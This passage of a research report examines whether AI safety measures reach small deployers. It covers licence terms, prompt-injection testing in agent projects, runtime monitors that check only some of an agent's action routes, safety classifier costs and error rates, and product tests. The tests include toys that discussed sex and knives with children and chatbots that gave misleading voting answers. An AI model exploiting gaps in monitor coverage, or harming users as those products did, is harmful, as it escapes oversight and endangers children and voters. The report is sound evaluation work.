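An MIT licence on a repository normally covers the code that its developer wrote. The model has its own licence, and many of these projects probably don't include a copy of the model. Instead, when someone runs the program, it downloads the model from Hugging Face, which displays the model's licence.

Jewitt and colleagues note that an application must include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. The MIT licence does not forbid a developer from including a second licence for the model, so a project labelled MIT can still comply with those terms.

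In a side result from the same study, 81.5% of repositories that call a proprietary model through an API also had a permissive licence. The provider's usage policy applies to those developers whatever licence they put on their own code, so the label alone proves little about whether usage restrictions survive.

The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. Under two older sets of rules, only 1.1% and 3.2% of links at the same stage of the chain counted as conflicts. Those rules were designed for conventional software, so they probably miss real conflicts over banned uses. But the researchers' own rate would fall to 5.3% if links from machine-learning licences to permissive ones did not count as conflicts.

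The labels are still some evidence. The scanner could detect several licences in one repository, so a project that included the Llama licence in an ordinary licence file should have counted as keeping it, but very few projects did. However, the scanner could not detect terms that a firm had put on its website or in its contracts. If Hearthline published its code under the MIT licence and wrote BigScience's bans into its agreement with letting agents, the study would record a conflict even though Hearthline had met its obligation.

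Public code is also a poor sample of commercial products, whose code is usually private. In their later audit, the researchers excluded "toy" projects, meaning those with no GitHub stars, which removed 60% of the repositories. The 2025 study describes no such filter, so much of what it measured may be coursework and experiments with no users to whom the terms could pass.

### Whether anyone passes on the text

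A more direct test is to look for the licence text itself. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* for models under the MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences. These permissive licences ban no uses, but anyone who redistributes the work must keep the licence text and copyright notice with it.

Most models had no licence text for applications to keep. Of 4,077 models with one of these labels, 171 (4.2%) included the full licence text, and 132 (3.2%) included both the text and a copyright notice. Among 16,408 applications on GitHub, 74.2% included both for their own code. The researchers suggest that the design of the two sites explains the difference. GitHub projects conventionally have a licence file, while most publishers on Hugging Face only name the licence in the model card.

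Small developers are not mainly to blame for missing licence texts and notices. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven had both the licence text and a notice. Application developers can't easily pass on a text that the publisher never supplied, and this was the case for 907 applications using one popular model that converts sentences into numbers for search.

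The researchers then checked the applications built on the models that did supply both items. The application had kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 links between such a model and an application, or 5.75%. This is probably an underestimate, because the search needed an exact match apart from punctuation and capital letters, and in a check on 380 applications it missed every licence in 15% of them. Even a generous correction would leave the great majority of applications without the notice.

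This audit did not cover RAIL or Llama licences, and developers may take more care over a licence that bans uses than over an MIT notice. Permissive licences also require only people who redistribute a work to keep the notice, so an application that just downloads the model may not have to include it. But a copyright notice is often a single line, and few licence terms are easier to pass on. If developers so rarely keep it, they probably don't pass on a page of banned uses much more often. A deployer at the end of the chain would usually have to check the original model's page to find out what the licence forbids.

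### Whether the terms matter without a lawsuit

Restrictions that do reach a deployer may have little legal force. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues this mainly from US copyright law. A software licence works because copying the software without permission is unlawful, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because an automated process produces them and they serve a purely practical function. If this is right, users of a published model never needed permission, and the conditions lose their usual legal basis.

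A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley show a Hugging Face page that let people use a copy of a Stability AI image model but had no link to the terms. Someone who obtains a model this way probably hasn't agreed to any terms, so every application that leaves them out makes a later claim harder. US courts also disagree about whether federal copyright law overrides contracts that restrict copying of unprotected material, and narrow, specific bans might survive in some courts.

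By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even though people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. A public authority, the San Francisco City Attorney, did sue the owners of websites that misused open models. The 2025 follow-up still described behavioural clauses as untested in court.

Providers that rent out access can enforce their restrictions more simply, by closing the account. OpenAI did this to the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. A company that has released its weights cannot take them back. When unofficial copies of Meta's first Llama model spread in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted them but eventually gave up.

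Defenders of behavioural-use licences see value in them beyond the ability to sue. McDuff and colleagues argue that legislation moves slowly and has to be general, while developers know the weaknesses of their own models. For example, a licence can allow an error-prone translation model for leisure, where mistakes may be harmless, but prohibit it for medical documents, where they may be dangerous. They also see licences as a way to express what the field considers acceptable. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that RAIL licences can express commitments but cannot control downstream harm without wider oversight.

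Henderson and Lemley accept that, to avoid an expensive dispute, companies may follow terms that might not be enforceable, and that people tend to feel bound by contracts even when a court would not enforce them. But they fear that the terms deter honest safety researchers more than bad actors and give policymakers a false sense of security. They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly.

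The tracing studies are also relevant to this disagreement. A statement of norms can influence deployers only if they see it, and the bans seem to no longer be visible once a model becomes a product. The norms argument is therefore more convincing for developers who take a model directly from its original page than for the customers of the firms they supply.

Licences have had some effect through model hubs. Since 2023, Hugging Face has reserved the right to restrict content that violates "an applicable License". *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face removed, without anyone having to go to court, a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. The developer had built the model on a voice-conversion project whose custom licence prohibited political activities, and Hugging Face's staff cited that clause to justify the removal.

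The case also shows how such clauses can suppress legitimate speech. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would regard the singing model as lawful satire. Hugging Face at first concealed who had requested the removal, and later said it was the rights holder. In 2021, Chinese authorities had asked for similar voice models on GitHub to be removed, but many remained accessible from Europe.

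Hubs have less power over how people use a model after downloading it. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful online forum. Its staff said they had found no licence or access rule that would guarantee research-only use. Publishers on Hugging Face can require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. This strengthens any later contract claim, but Gorwa and Veale note that the site does not verify the details.

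Existing software scanners may reveal that a project contains a restricted model, but they are less able to show whether someone is using it for harassment or fraud. Unless a developer tests the finished product, it has to rely on complaints from the public. The 2025 follow-up suggests that larger organisations might have the resources to track how people use their models, while academics and small organisations may struggle to find out whether anyone is breaking their terms.

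## What code and download counts show about safety classifiers and testing tools

A safety classifier does nothing until someone writes code to run it, and in open-source applications anyone can look for that code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular AI agents. Most had some limit on what the agent could do, but only eight had tests that simulate deliberate attacks. Download counts are harder to interpret. People and programs downloaded one safety classifier more than a million times in a month, but the count doesn't show how many products run it.

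### Safety checks in 157 agent projects

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files, running commands or browsing the web. Dai and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and added projects from curated lists. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026, connected to a language model, included something a user could run, and gave the model at least one way to act. When they reran the searches, they got 5,852 hits before removing duplicates and ineligible projects. Nearly half of the final 157 projects were programming tools.

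The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They used automated searches and a language model to help find relevant files, then checked those files by hand. They recorded a safeguard only if they could point to the file that contained it, but they did not test whether it worked.

| What the project had | Projects | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before sensitive actions | 143 | 156 whose agent can reach outside services | 91.7% |
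| Sandboxing (running actions in an isolated space) | 103 | 148 whose agent can run commands | 69.6% |
| Protection for passwords and keys | 99 | 155 where these could leak | 63.9% |
| Limits on which sites or browser data the agent can use | 87 | 119 whose agent uses a browser | 73.1% |
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 157 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 157 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style tests | 78 | 157 | 49.7% |
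| Tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 157 | 5.1% |

The approval category includes ordinary access control, such as an access token that protects part of a program from outsiders, so the 91.7% is not the share of projects in which a person confirms each risky step.

The 49.7% figure is also a poor measure of red-teaming, because the category combines simulated attacks with benchmarks of how well an agent does its job. The 5.1% figure is a better measure, because it covers tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's rules, and for prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file steers the agent away from what its user wanted. Nous Research's hermes-agent, for example, has such tests for its scheduled tasks.

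The broader category of security and safety tests mostly checks whether a particular safeguard works. The developers of browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, test that it cannot open sites on a blocked list and that it removes password fields from its record of a page. These tests are like ordinary software tests because the developer knows in advance what the program should do. A red-team test also requires someone to think up attacks, which may be why so few projects have one.

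Of the projects that Dai and colleagues thought needed tests for prompt injection, 97.8% had none, so at most three had them. Eight projects had such tests, so at least five of those were projects that Dai and colleagues did not think needed them.

These figures cover safety practices in general, and developers probably built many of the safeguards themselves. The paper has no category for safety classifiers and does not count users of PyRIT or other published red-teaming software. But a project that ran PyRIT as part of its public tests would probably have been among the eight, which suggests that few of these projects did. Others may have red-teamed their agents privately, which only surveys could detect.

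The 157 projects are not a sample of small developers either, since they include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and the results do not separate large companies from small teams. The 100-star requirement also excluded most small prototypes. Less popular agents probably have lower rates if they resemble less popular models, whose cards are less complete. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed independently, so small differences between the categories mean little.

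### How many of an agent's actions a check covers

Even a working safeguard covers only the actions that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent can act and worked out how many could be inspected by different runtime controls, which are software that checks an agent's actions as it runs.

A gateway between the agent and its external tools covers one to three of the 15 routes, depending on how the deployer sets it up. Controls built into the agent's own software cover five. Toyoda and colleagues place NeMo Guardrails in this group based on its documentation. Controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13. These totals exclude routes whose coverage depends on installation details.

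Most of the classified products had narrower coverage, which there are good reasons to choose. A kernel-level control can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool request or conversation led to it, and it also records the activity of unrelated programs. It has to run on the same machine as the agent, which adds to the cost of deployment. A gateway monitors fewer actions but has access to the whole request, so a deployer can write more precise rules for it.

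The researchers tested their predictions by running a fixed set of 15 actions on real installations and comparing each control's records with those of a separate monitor. The results matched the predictions for the kinds of action they tried, though the kernel-level product checked only seven of the 15 actions. That is fewer than its position would allow, because coverage also depends on which events a product watches. The test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the predictions rest on analysis of the designs.

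The routes are not equally common or equally dangerous, so a control that covers five of the 15 does not necessarily remove a third of the risk. "Checked" means only that the control examined the action, not that it made the right decision. Still, the results limit what a code search can establish, because a project can include NeMo Guardrails even though the tool may never check many of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 157 projects they studied, where developers often protected one way of performing an action and left another less clearly protected.

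### Downloads of safety classifiers

Download counts cover private products as well as public code, at least in principle. The figures for individual classifiers differ enormously.

| Classifier | Where | Downloads | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Hugging Face | 1,334,225 in a month | June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Hugging Face | 59,013 in a month | June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Hugging Face | 5,595 in a month | August 2026 |
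| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | LM Studio | About 8,200, probably since release | August 2026 |

The first figure comes from the model page for the classifier by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, and the next two from the pages for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The pattern fits the hardware each model needs. Qwen's classifier has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a modest machine. OpenAI's larger model has 117 billion and needs an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for data centres. The most convenient classifier may therefore be the most used, but the counts are not enough to confirm this.

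Automated downloads are one reason download counts don't show how many products use a model. A cloud server that fetches the model every time it starts can add hundreds of downloads a month for a single product, while a firm that keeps its own copy may add only one. The Qwen classifier's page had nine discussion threads in late August, which is very few for a model with so many downloads and suggests that most of the downloads are automated. Some of those automated downloads may still come from real products.

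Researchers also download classifiers to compare them rather than to protect users. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares its model with Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma and several others. One such comparison can add to the download counts of half a dozen classifiers.

The official counts also leave out downloads of copies that others distribute. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, distributes its own copy of *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, which has a separate total. People also upload copies to Hugging Face, and each copy has its own count. scikit-plots' *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* had 15 downloads in a month, and TensorBlock's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-GGUF*, a compressed version of Meta's classifier, had 38 in a month in spring 2025. Some pages have no count. Hugging Face does not track downloads of xiaoyao9184's *Qwen3-0.6B (ONNX Runtime GenAI)*, a converted copy of an ordinary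 language model, according to a notice on its page.

Hosted services are probably the largest omission from download counts. Cloudflare hosts *llama-guard-3-8b* and DeepInfra hosts *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, and customers can send text to either classifier. Thousands of deployers could do this without adding a download. The same is true of moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and of the filters that many providers build into their models' APIs. Small deployers have the most reason to choose these options, because they avoid running a GPU. Download counts may therefore miss the small firms this report is about.

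The ratio of a classifier's downloads to those of the chat models it could protect is not an adoption rate, because one copy of a classifier can check messages for several chat models, and many people who download a chat model never put it in a product. A low ratio could mean that deployers neglect safety, or just that most people who downloaded the chat models were experimenting on their own computers.

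Installation counts for guardrail frameworks and red-teaming software have much the same faults. These tools include NeMo Guardrails and PyRIT, as well as garak, which sends a model a large set of known attacks, and Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. A team that sets up a fresh test environment after every code change may install the same package dozens of times a day. It would add far more to the count than a team that installs the package once and spends months using it to attack its own product, even though the second team would be the more serious user.

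### Delay, hardware and wrongly blocked messages

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, describe current open classifiers as having 1 to 9 billion parameters. On an ordinary processor (CPU), they write, such models take seconds to check one message. The range of sizes is now wider, since Qwen's smallest classifier has 0.6 billion parameters and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, but the popular Llama Guard 3 models fall within it.

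In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) timed a range of classifiers and services. Llama Guard averaged 1.5 seconds on harmless prompts and 1.0 seconds on attacks. Hosted services were faster, with Microsoft's Azure Content Safety taking 0.07 seconds, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 0.2 seconds and OpenAI's moderation service just under 0.3 seconds. General-purpose language models that reasoned step by step before deciding were among the best at detecting attacks, but the slowest took almost nine seconds. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and whose own service did well in the tests, so their ranking of products deserves some caution. The delays are less open to dispute, though they depend on hardware and network connections and may have changed since.

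Their results also show why a low rate of false alarms is not enough. Azure's service had a perfect score of 1.0 on two sets of ordinary prompts and one set of prompts that look harmful but aren't. On one set of attacks it scored 0.01, which suggests it let nearly all of them through. Bedrock had the opposite problem. It did well on most of the attacks but scored 0.11 on one set of ordinary prompts.

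Suppose Hearthline, the invented small firm with the tenant chatbot, receives 2,000 user messages a day and checks both the message and the chatbot's reply with Llama Guard 3. TensorBlock's 8-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model is an 8.5 GB file, so Hearthline would need a GPU with perhaps 12 GB of memory, in addition to whatever the chatbot's own model uses. At 1.5 seconds a check, each exchange would take about three seconds longer, the sort of delay that led Hearthline's engineer to switch the classifier off.

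The 4,000 checks would use the GPU for only 100 minutes a day, or 7% of its capacity, but Hearthline would have to keep it available around the clock. A larger company could spread the same fixed cost over many more users.

Renting the classifier would be cheap at this volume. If each check used 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge), Hearthline would use 120 million tokens a month. That would cost about $58 at Cloudflare's listed price of $0.484 per million input tokens. DeepInfra lists Llama Guard 4 at $0.18 per million, or about $22 a month. Tenants' messages would pass through another company's servers, although Cloudflare says it retains no data.

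Hearthline could also hide part of the delay by checking the user's message while the chatbot writes its reply, then discarding the reply if the message is unsafe. The delay from checking the reply is harder to hide, because an ordinary classifier has to wait for the complete text. Qwen offers a second version of its classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that monitors a reply as the chatbot writes it. Either method takes more engineering than checking the message before the chatbot starts its reply and checking the reply after it finishes.

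The classifier also blocks some harmless messages by mistake. In tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts, which for Hearthline would mean 96 messages a day. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many prompts that looked harmful. A smaller version, with 1 billion parameters, needs less hardware but flagged 11.5%.

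Newer classifiers may wrongly flag fewer harmless prompts. HaloGuard's developers report that its 4-billion-parameter model wrongly flags 3.5% of them, slightly fewer than the smaller version. They also reviewed the harmful prompts the model seemed to miss and found that most were harmless prompts that the benchmark had mislabelled, so published error rates partly reflect mistakes in the tests. HaloGuard checks only what users write, not the chatbot's replies.

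### Classifiers for ordinary processors

da Cruz Filho and colleagues set out to remove the need for a GPU. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm. They then trained much smaller models to reproduce those labels, a technique known as distillation. The labelling took about eight hours on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, which is within reach of a small company.

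The table compares two of the resulting models with their teacher model. The delays are for a server with two virtual processor cores.

| Classifier | Parameters | Median delay per prompt | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | Not tested | 4.8% | 26.4% |
| Small language model (based on Qwen2.5) | 0.5 billion | 179 milliseconds | 3.8% | 29.2% |
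| DistilBERT | 66 million | 28 milliseconds | 10.3% | 22.9% |

DistilBERT, a compact model that reads text but cannot write it, is fast enough that users would not notice the delay. It misses fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 but flags about twice as many harmless ones. The small language model's error rates are both closer to Llama Guard's, and it is still much faster than a large classifier on the same kind of machine. However, its error rates were measured on the full version and its delay on a compressed version, which was somewhat worse at identifying the kind of harm.

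All three models miss roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, so most of this weakness in the small ones was already present in the larger one. Firms can also use them commercially, because the researchers trained their models only on data whose licences allow it. This restriction reduced quality little, since adding restricted data made hardly any difference in a test on one of their simplest models.

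For Hearthline, the main obstacle would be language. da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained and tested their models only in English, while many of Hearthline's tenants write in Polish. Llama Guard 3 isn't an obvious alternative, because Polish is not among the eight languages Mozilla.ai's documentation lists for it. HaloGuard's training data includes Polish, and Qwen advertises support for 119 languages and dialects. Hearthline would still have to test either model on its own tenants' messages, because a benchmark of weapons and self-harm prompts is weak evidence of how well a classifier recognises housing discrimination.

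## What deployed products disclose and how they behave when tested

Most commercial AI products run on private code, so outsiders can learn about their safeguards only from what companies publish and from testing the products. Few companies publish safety results for their AI agents, and those that do are mostly large laboratories. Tests of products from smaller firms have found serious failures, such as toys for young children talking about sex. But a failed test seldom shows whether the firm had no safeguard or one that didn't work.

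### What agent makers publish

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 AI agents available at the end of 2024. The team relied on public information and asked each developer for corrections, and 36% replied.

| Publicly available | Agents | Share of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| Safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| Results of an external safety evaluation | 6 | 9.0% |
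| Results of an internal safety evaluation | 5 | 7.5% |

Most of the agents with published safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and very few came from anyone else. But smaller developers were not generally secretive. Academic groups released the code for 16 of their 18 agents, so anyone could check those 16 for safeguards even if their makers had never written a safety policy.

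*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer products in more depth. It has 45 fields of information for each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%) were empty. The index's totals imply that only about 8% of the other entries were empty.

The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one. The AI Transparency Atlas found a similar gap between large and small model providers.

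An empty field is not always a bad sign. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, one of the eight fields records known security incidents, and a product may have had none. Companies may also test their agents and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

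The two editions of the AI Agent Index do not reliably show a trend, because both the fields and the rules for choosing agents changed. In the first edition, 19.4% of agents had a public safety policy, and in the second, half referred to a safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The index's *Further Details* page lists only nine fields that stayed the same, with 16 new ones, 16 adapted from older fields and eight dropped. To enter the second edition, an agent needed at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in the field. A developer could count as prominent by having signed public AI safety commitments. Developers that have signed them are more likely than most to publish a safety framework, so the selection rules probably raised the share.

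Because of the same rules, the second edition contains little information about small firms. It also leaves out agents built for a single field, so the tenant chatbot from Hearthline, the invented firm, would not have qualified even with a million users. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller agents may follow different patterns. Well-funded companies disclose so little about their widely used products that small firms probably don't disclose more, but the index did not measure that.

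### Relying on the model underneath

Nearly all the agents in the 2025 edition run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the companies behind those models and some Chinese developers use their own. Leon Staufer, the lead author, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model, while disclosing little or nothing about the agent they built on it.

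Deployers have some reason to rely on the model provider's testing. A laboratory can afford far more testing than most of its customers, and because so many products share three model families, evaluators can concentrate on those. For a product that only answers questions, the provider's tests may cover many of the risks.

Tests of the underlying model cover much less once a product can take actions, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions, which the model's provider may never see. If Hearthline let its chatbot cancel flat viewings, those tests would not show whether one tenant could get it to cancel another's viewing. Perplexity, for example, had published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, its agent that operates a web browser. Security researchers reported several prompt injection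 vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025.

Many small deployers build their agents on a business platform such as Zapier or Salesforce rather than directly on a model. These platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection. Of the 13 business products in the index, seven had documented options for guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. The business products also had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. A shop owner who builds an agent on one of these platforms may therefore have to switch on a safeguard that they assume is already running.

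HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building sales and marketing agents, is a rare example of a commercial product whose maker names a published safety tool. HubSpot uses PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of free safety tools, which includes Llama Guard. It also had an outside security firm try to break into the product, but it has published neither the method nor the results, so readers can't tell from its documents how much PurpleLlama catches. Customers remain responsible for safeguards specific to the agents they build. HubSpot is a large company, so this is weak evidence about small ones.

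Responsibility for telling people that they are talking to an AI likewise tends to pass from developers to the businesses that deploy their products. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, as Anthropic does in its usage policy, so whether the public is told can depend on a small business that has never read the platform's policy.

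### Safeguards that stay in the provider's own app

A deployer that relies on its model provider also needs to know which of the provider's safeguards come with the API, because some may exist only in the consumer app. This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026.

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Its founder describes the test in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers asked the services about 63 closely contested races, using common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

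In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The services refused to answer, returned an error or gave no response for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

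In McQue's NPR report on the findings, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through an API. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms*, 2026), so missing safeguards are probably not the main reason for Claude's poor result. Anthropic's statement still matters to deployers because it confirms that a product built on the API may lack safeguards that Claude's own website has.

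The clearest evidence of a gap comes from the 2024 election campaign. That January, journalists at Proof News and their research partners put voting questions to five models through APIs, and election experts rated more than 130 answers. All five models often gave inaccurate and harmful answers. Meta and Google objected that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accurate voting information. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports on a test in which the journalists put six of the questions to the consumer versions of four chatbots.

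Meta AI answered every question with a link to a US government website, and Gemini consistently suggested a Google search. Through their APIs, the two companies' models had returned inaccurate information. ChatGPT and Claude never gave the links to voter information that their makers had promised, though some of their answers were better than before. When asked about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, both chatbots indicated that the law forbids wearing campaign clothing near a polling place. Through the API, GPT-4 had answered that the hat was allowed.

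The journalists had chosen only six questions, all of which the models had already got wrong, so some answers might have improved by chance. The companies had also seen the questions in advance. Neither problem easily explains why Meta AI and Gemini gave the same stock reply every time. Those replies look like a safeguard that the companies had added to their own apps but not to their APIs.

A two-person firm building a voting helper on Meta's or Google's API in early 2024 would have had to write its own version of those replies, if it knew they existed. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta expected such firms to read a guide to responsible use, but that its spokesman wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. As of 2026, Anthropic has recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to people who ask whom or what to vote for, but a deployer that uses the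 API presumably still has to write similar instructions itself.

### Custom chatbots in the GPT Store

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files, usually without programming. OpenAI hosts them and lists them in its GPT Store. Many of their makers are individuals, so the store is one of the easier places to observe very small deployers.

*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) tested 1,000 of these products with automated scripts that simulated security breaches. It also identified products that broke OpenAI's usage policy, including Slot Machine Scout, which offered help with gambling, and Anti-Communist GPT, which dealt with a political subject. These examples show that products with forbidden purposes had reached the store, but not how common they were.

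In both cases the product's name reveals its purpose, so the violation was not a slip that a better filter would have caught. The maker had either not read the policy or ignored it. OpenAI also accepted both products into its store, although it could read their names and descriptions. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for evaluating whether custom GPTs comply with policy. Such automated checks suit a store with far too many products to test by hand.

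Custom GPTs are less useful for estimating how many deployers adopt safety tools. Their makers write instructions inside ChatGPT and have no obvious place to install a tool like Llama Guard. When a custom GPT refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may be due entirely to OpenAI's work.

### Toys with chatbots

AI toys are a better test of what small deployers do, because a toy company has to turn a general-purpose model into a product for children. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund set out to test four toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two robots. The group could test only three because one robot could not keep a stable internet connection, according to Briefly's *trouble in toyland*.

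Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore start-up FoloToy, discussed sex at length and told testers where to find knives and matches. A day after the report appeared, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks when PIRG retested it the following month.

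PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and suggested where to find knives and other hazards. Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as 3. Both toys' filters became less reliable during longer conversations. Kumma did well this time and cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

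Two of the seven toys failed (29%), but that rate may not hold for the whole market, because seven toys are too few and a consumer group has good reason to pick ones that worry it. The testers were also adults looking for problems, so the result does not show how often a child would hear such things. Still, a toy for three-year-olds should not give these answers at all, and Alilo's bunny gave them two years in a row.

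The toys also show that a usage policy achieves little when nobody checks who is building what. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG found in March 2026 that major AI companies asked toy developers for only an email address and a credit card before giving them access. PIRG's researchers built teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. In November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of such toys. They pointed to a plush bunny for children aged 3 and over that could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

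OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy shows that a provider can enforce its rules against a small deployer within a day. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group published the evidence, and a firm whose product nobody tests is much less likely to lose its access.

### Nothing installed, or something that failed

A toy that tells a child where to find knives may have no safety filter, or it may have one that failed to catch the question. The difference matters to publishers of free safety tools. If firms install no tools, publishers need to reach them or make installation easier, but if firms install tools that fail, wider adoption will do little good until the tools improve.

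After testing toys, PIRG said it was "obvious" that some toy companies had added guardrails, because their toys behaved more suitably for children than chatbots for adults do (2025 report, quoted in FlowingData, 2025). This comparison offers some evidence of added guardrails, whereas a refusal alone could come from the underlying model. PIRG also found that the guardrails varied in quality and sometimes broke down completely.

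Ropet's robotic pet has a "Minor Mode" that the company claims stops it from taking new photos. Ropet had evidently thought about the risk, but in PIRG's 2026 tests the pet still took photos with the mode switched on.

Retests are useful but can be hard to interpret. Kumma's improvement suggests that a start-up could add decent safeguards once it had a strong reason to. FoloToy may have installed its first proper filter, repaired a weak one, or changed the model. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. When its bunny later failed again, PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place" was insufficient, but outsiders cannot tell whether Alilo's changes failed or it made none.

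Before the midterms, NPR tested five chatbots from large providers. Bot Mutiny reports that all five first declined to recommend candidates, but four then gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative test user. The initial refusals are good evidence of a rule against recommending candidates, but they don't show whether it came from training, written instructions or a separate filter. The result shows that large firms' safeguards can be ineffective too.

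When a product is built on someone else's model, a tester could better distinguish between the explanations by asking the product and the model alone the same questions. Suppose a tester sends 100 unsafe questions to the model behind Hearthline's chatbot and it answers 40 of them. If the chatbot answers only 10, Hearthline has added something that works, perhaps a classifier or just well-written instructions. If the chatbot answers 39, the comparison can't show whether Hearthline has no classifier or has one that fails because the questions are in Polish.

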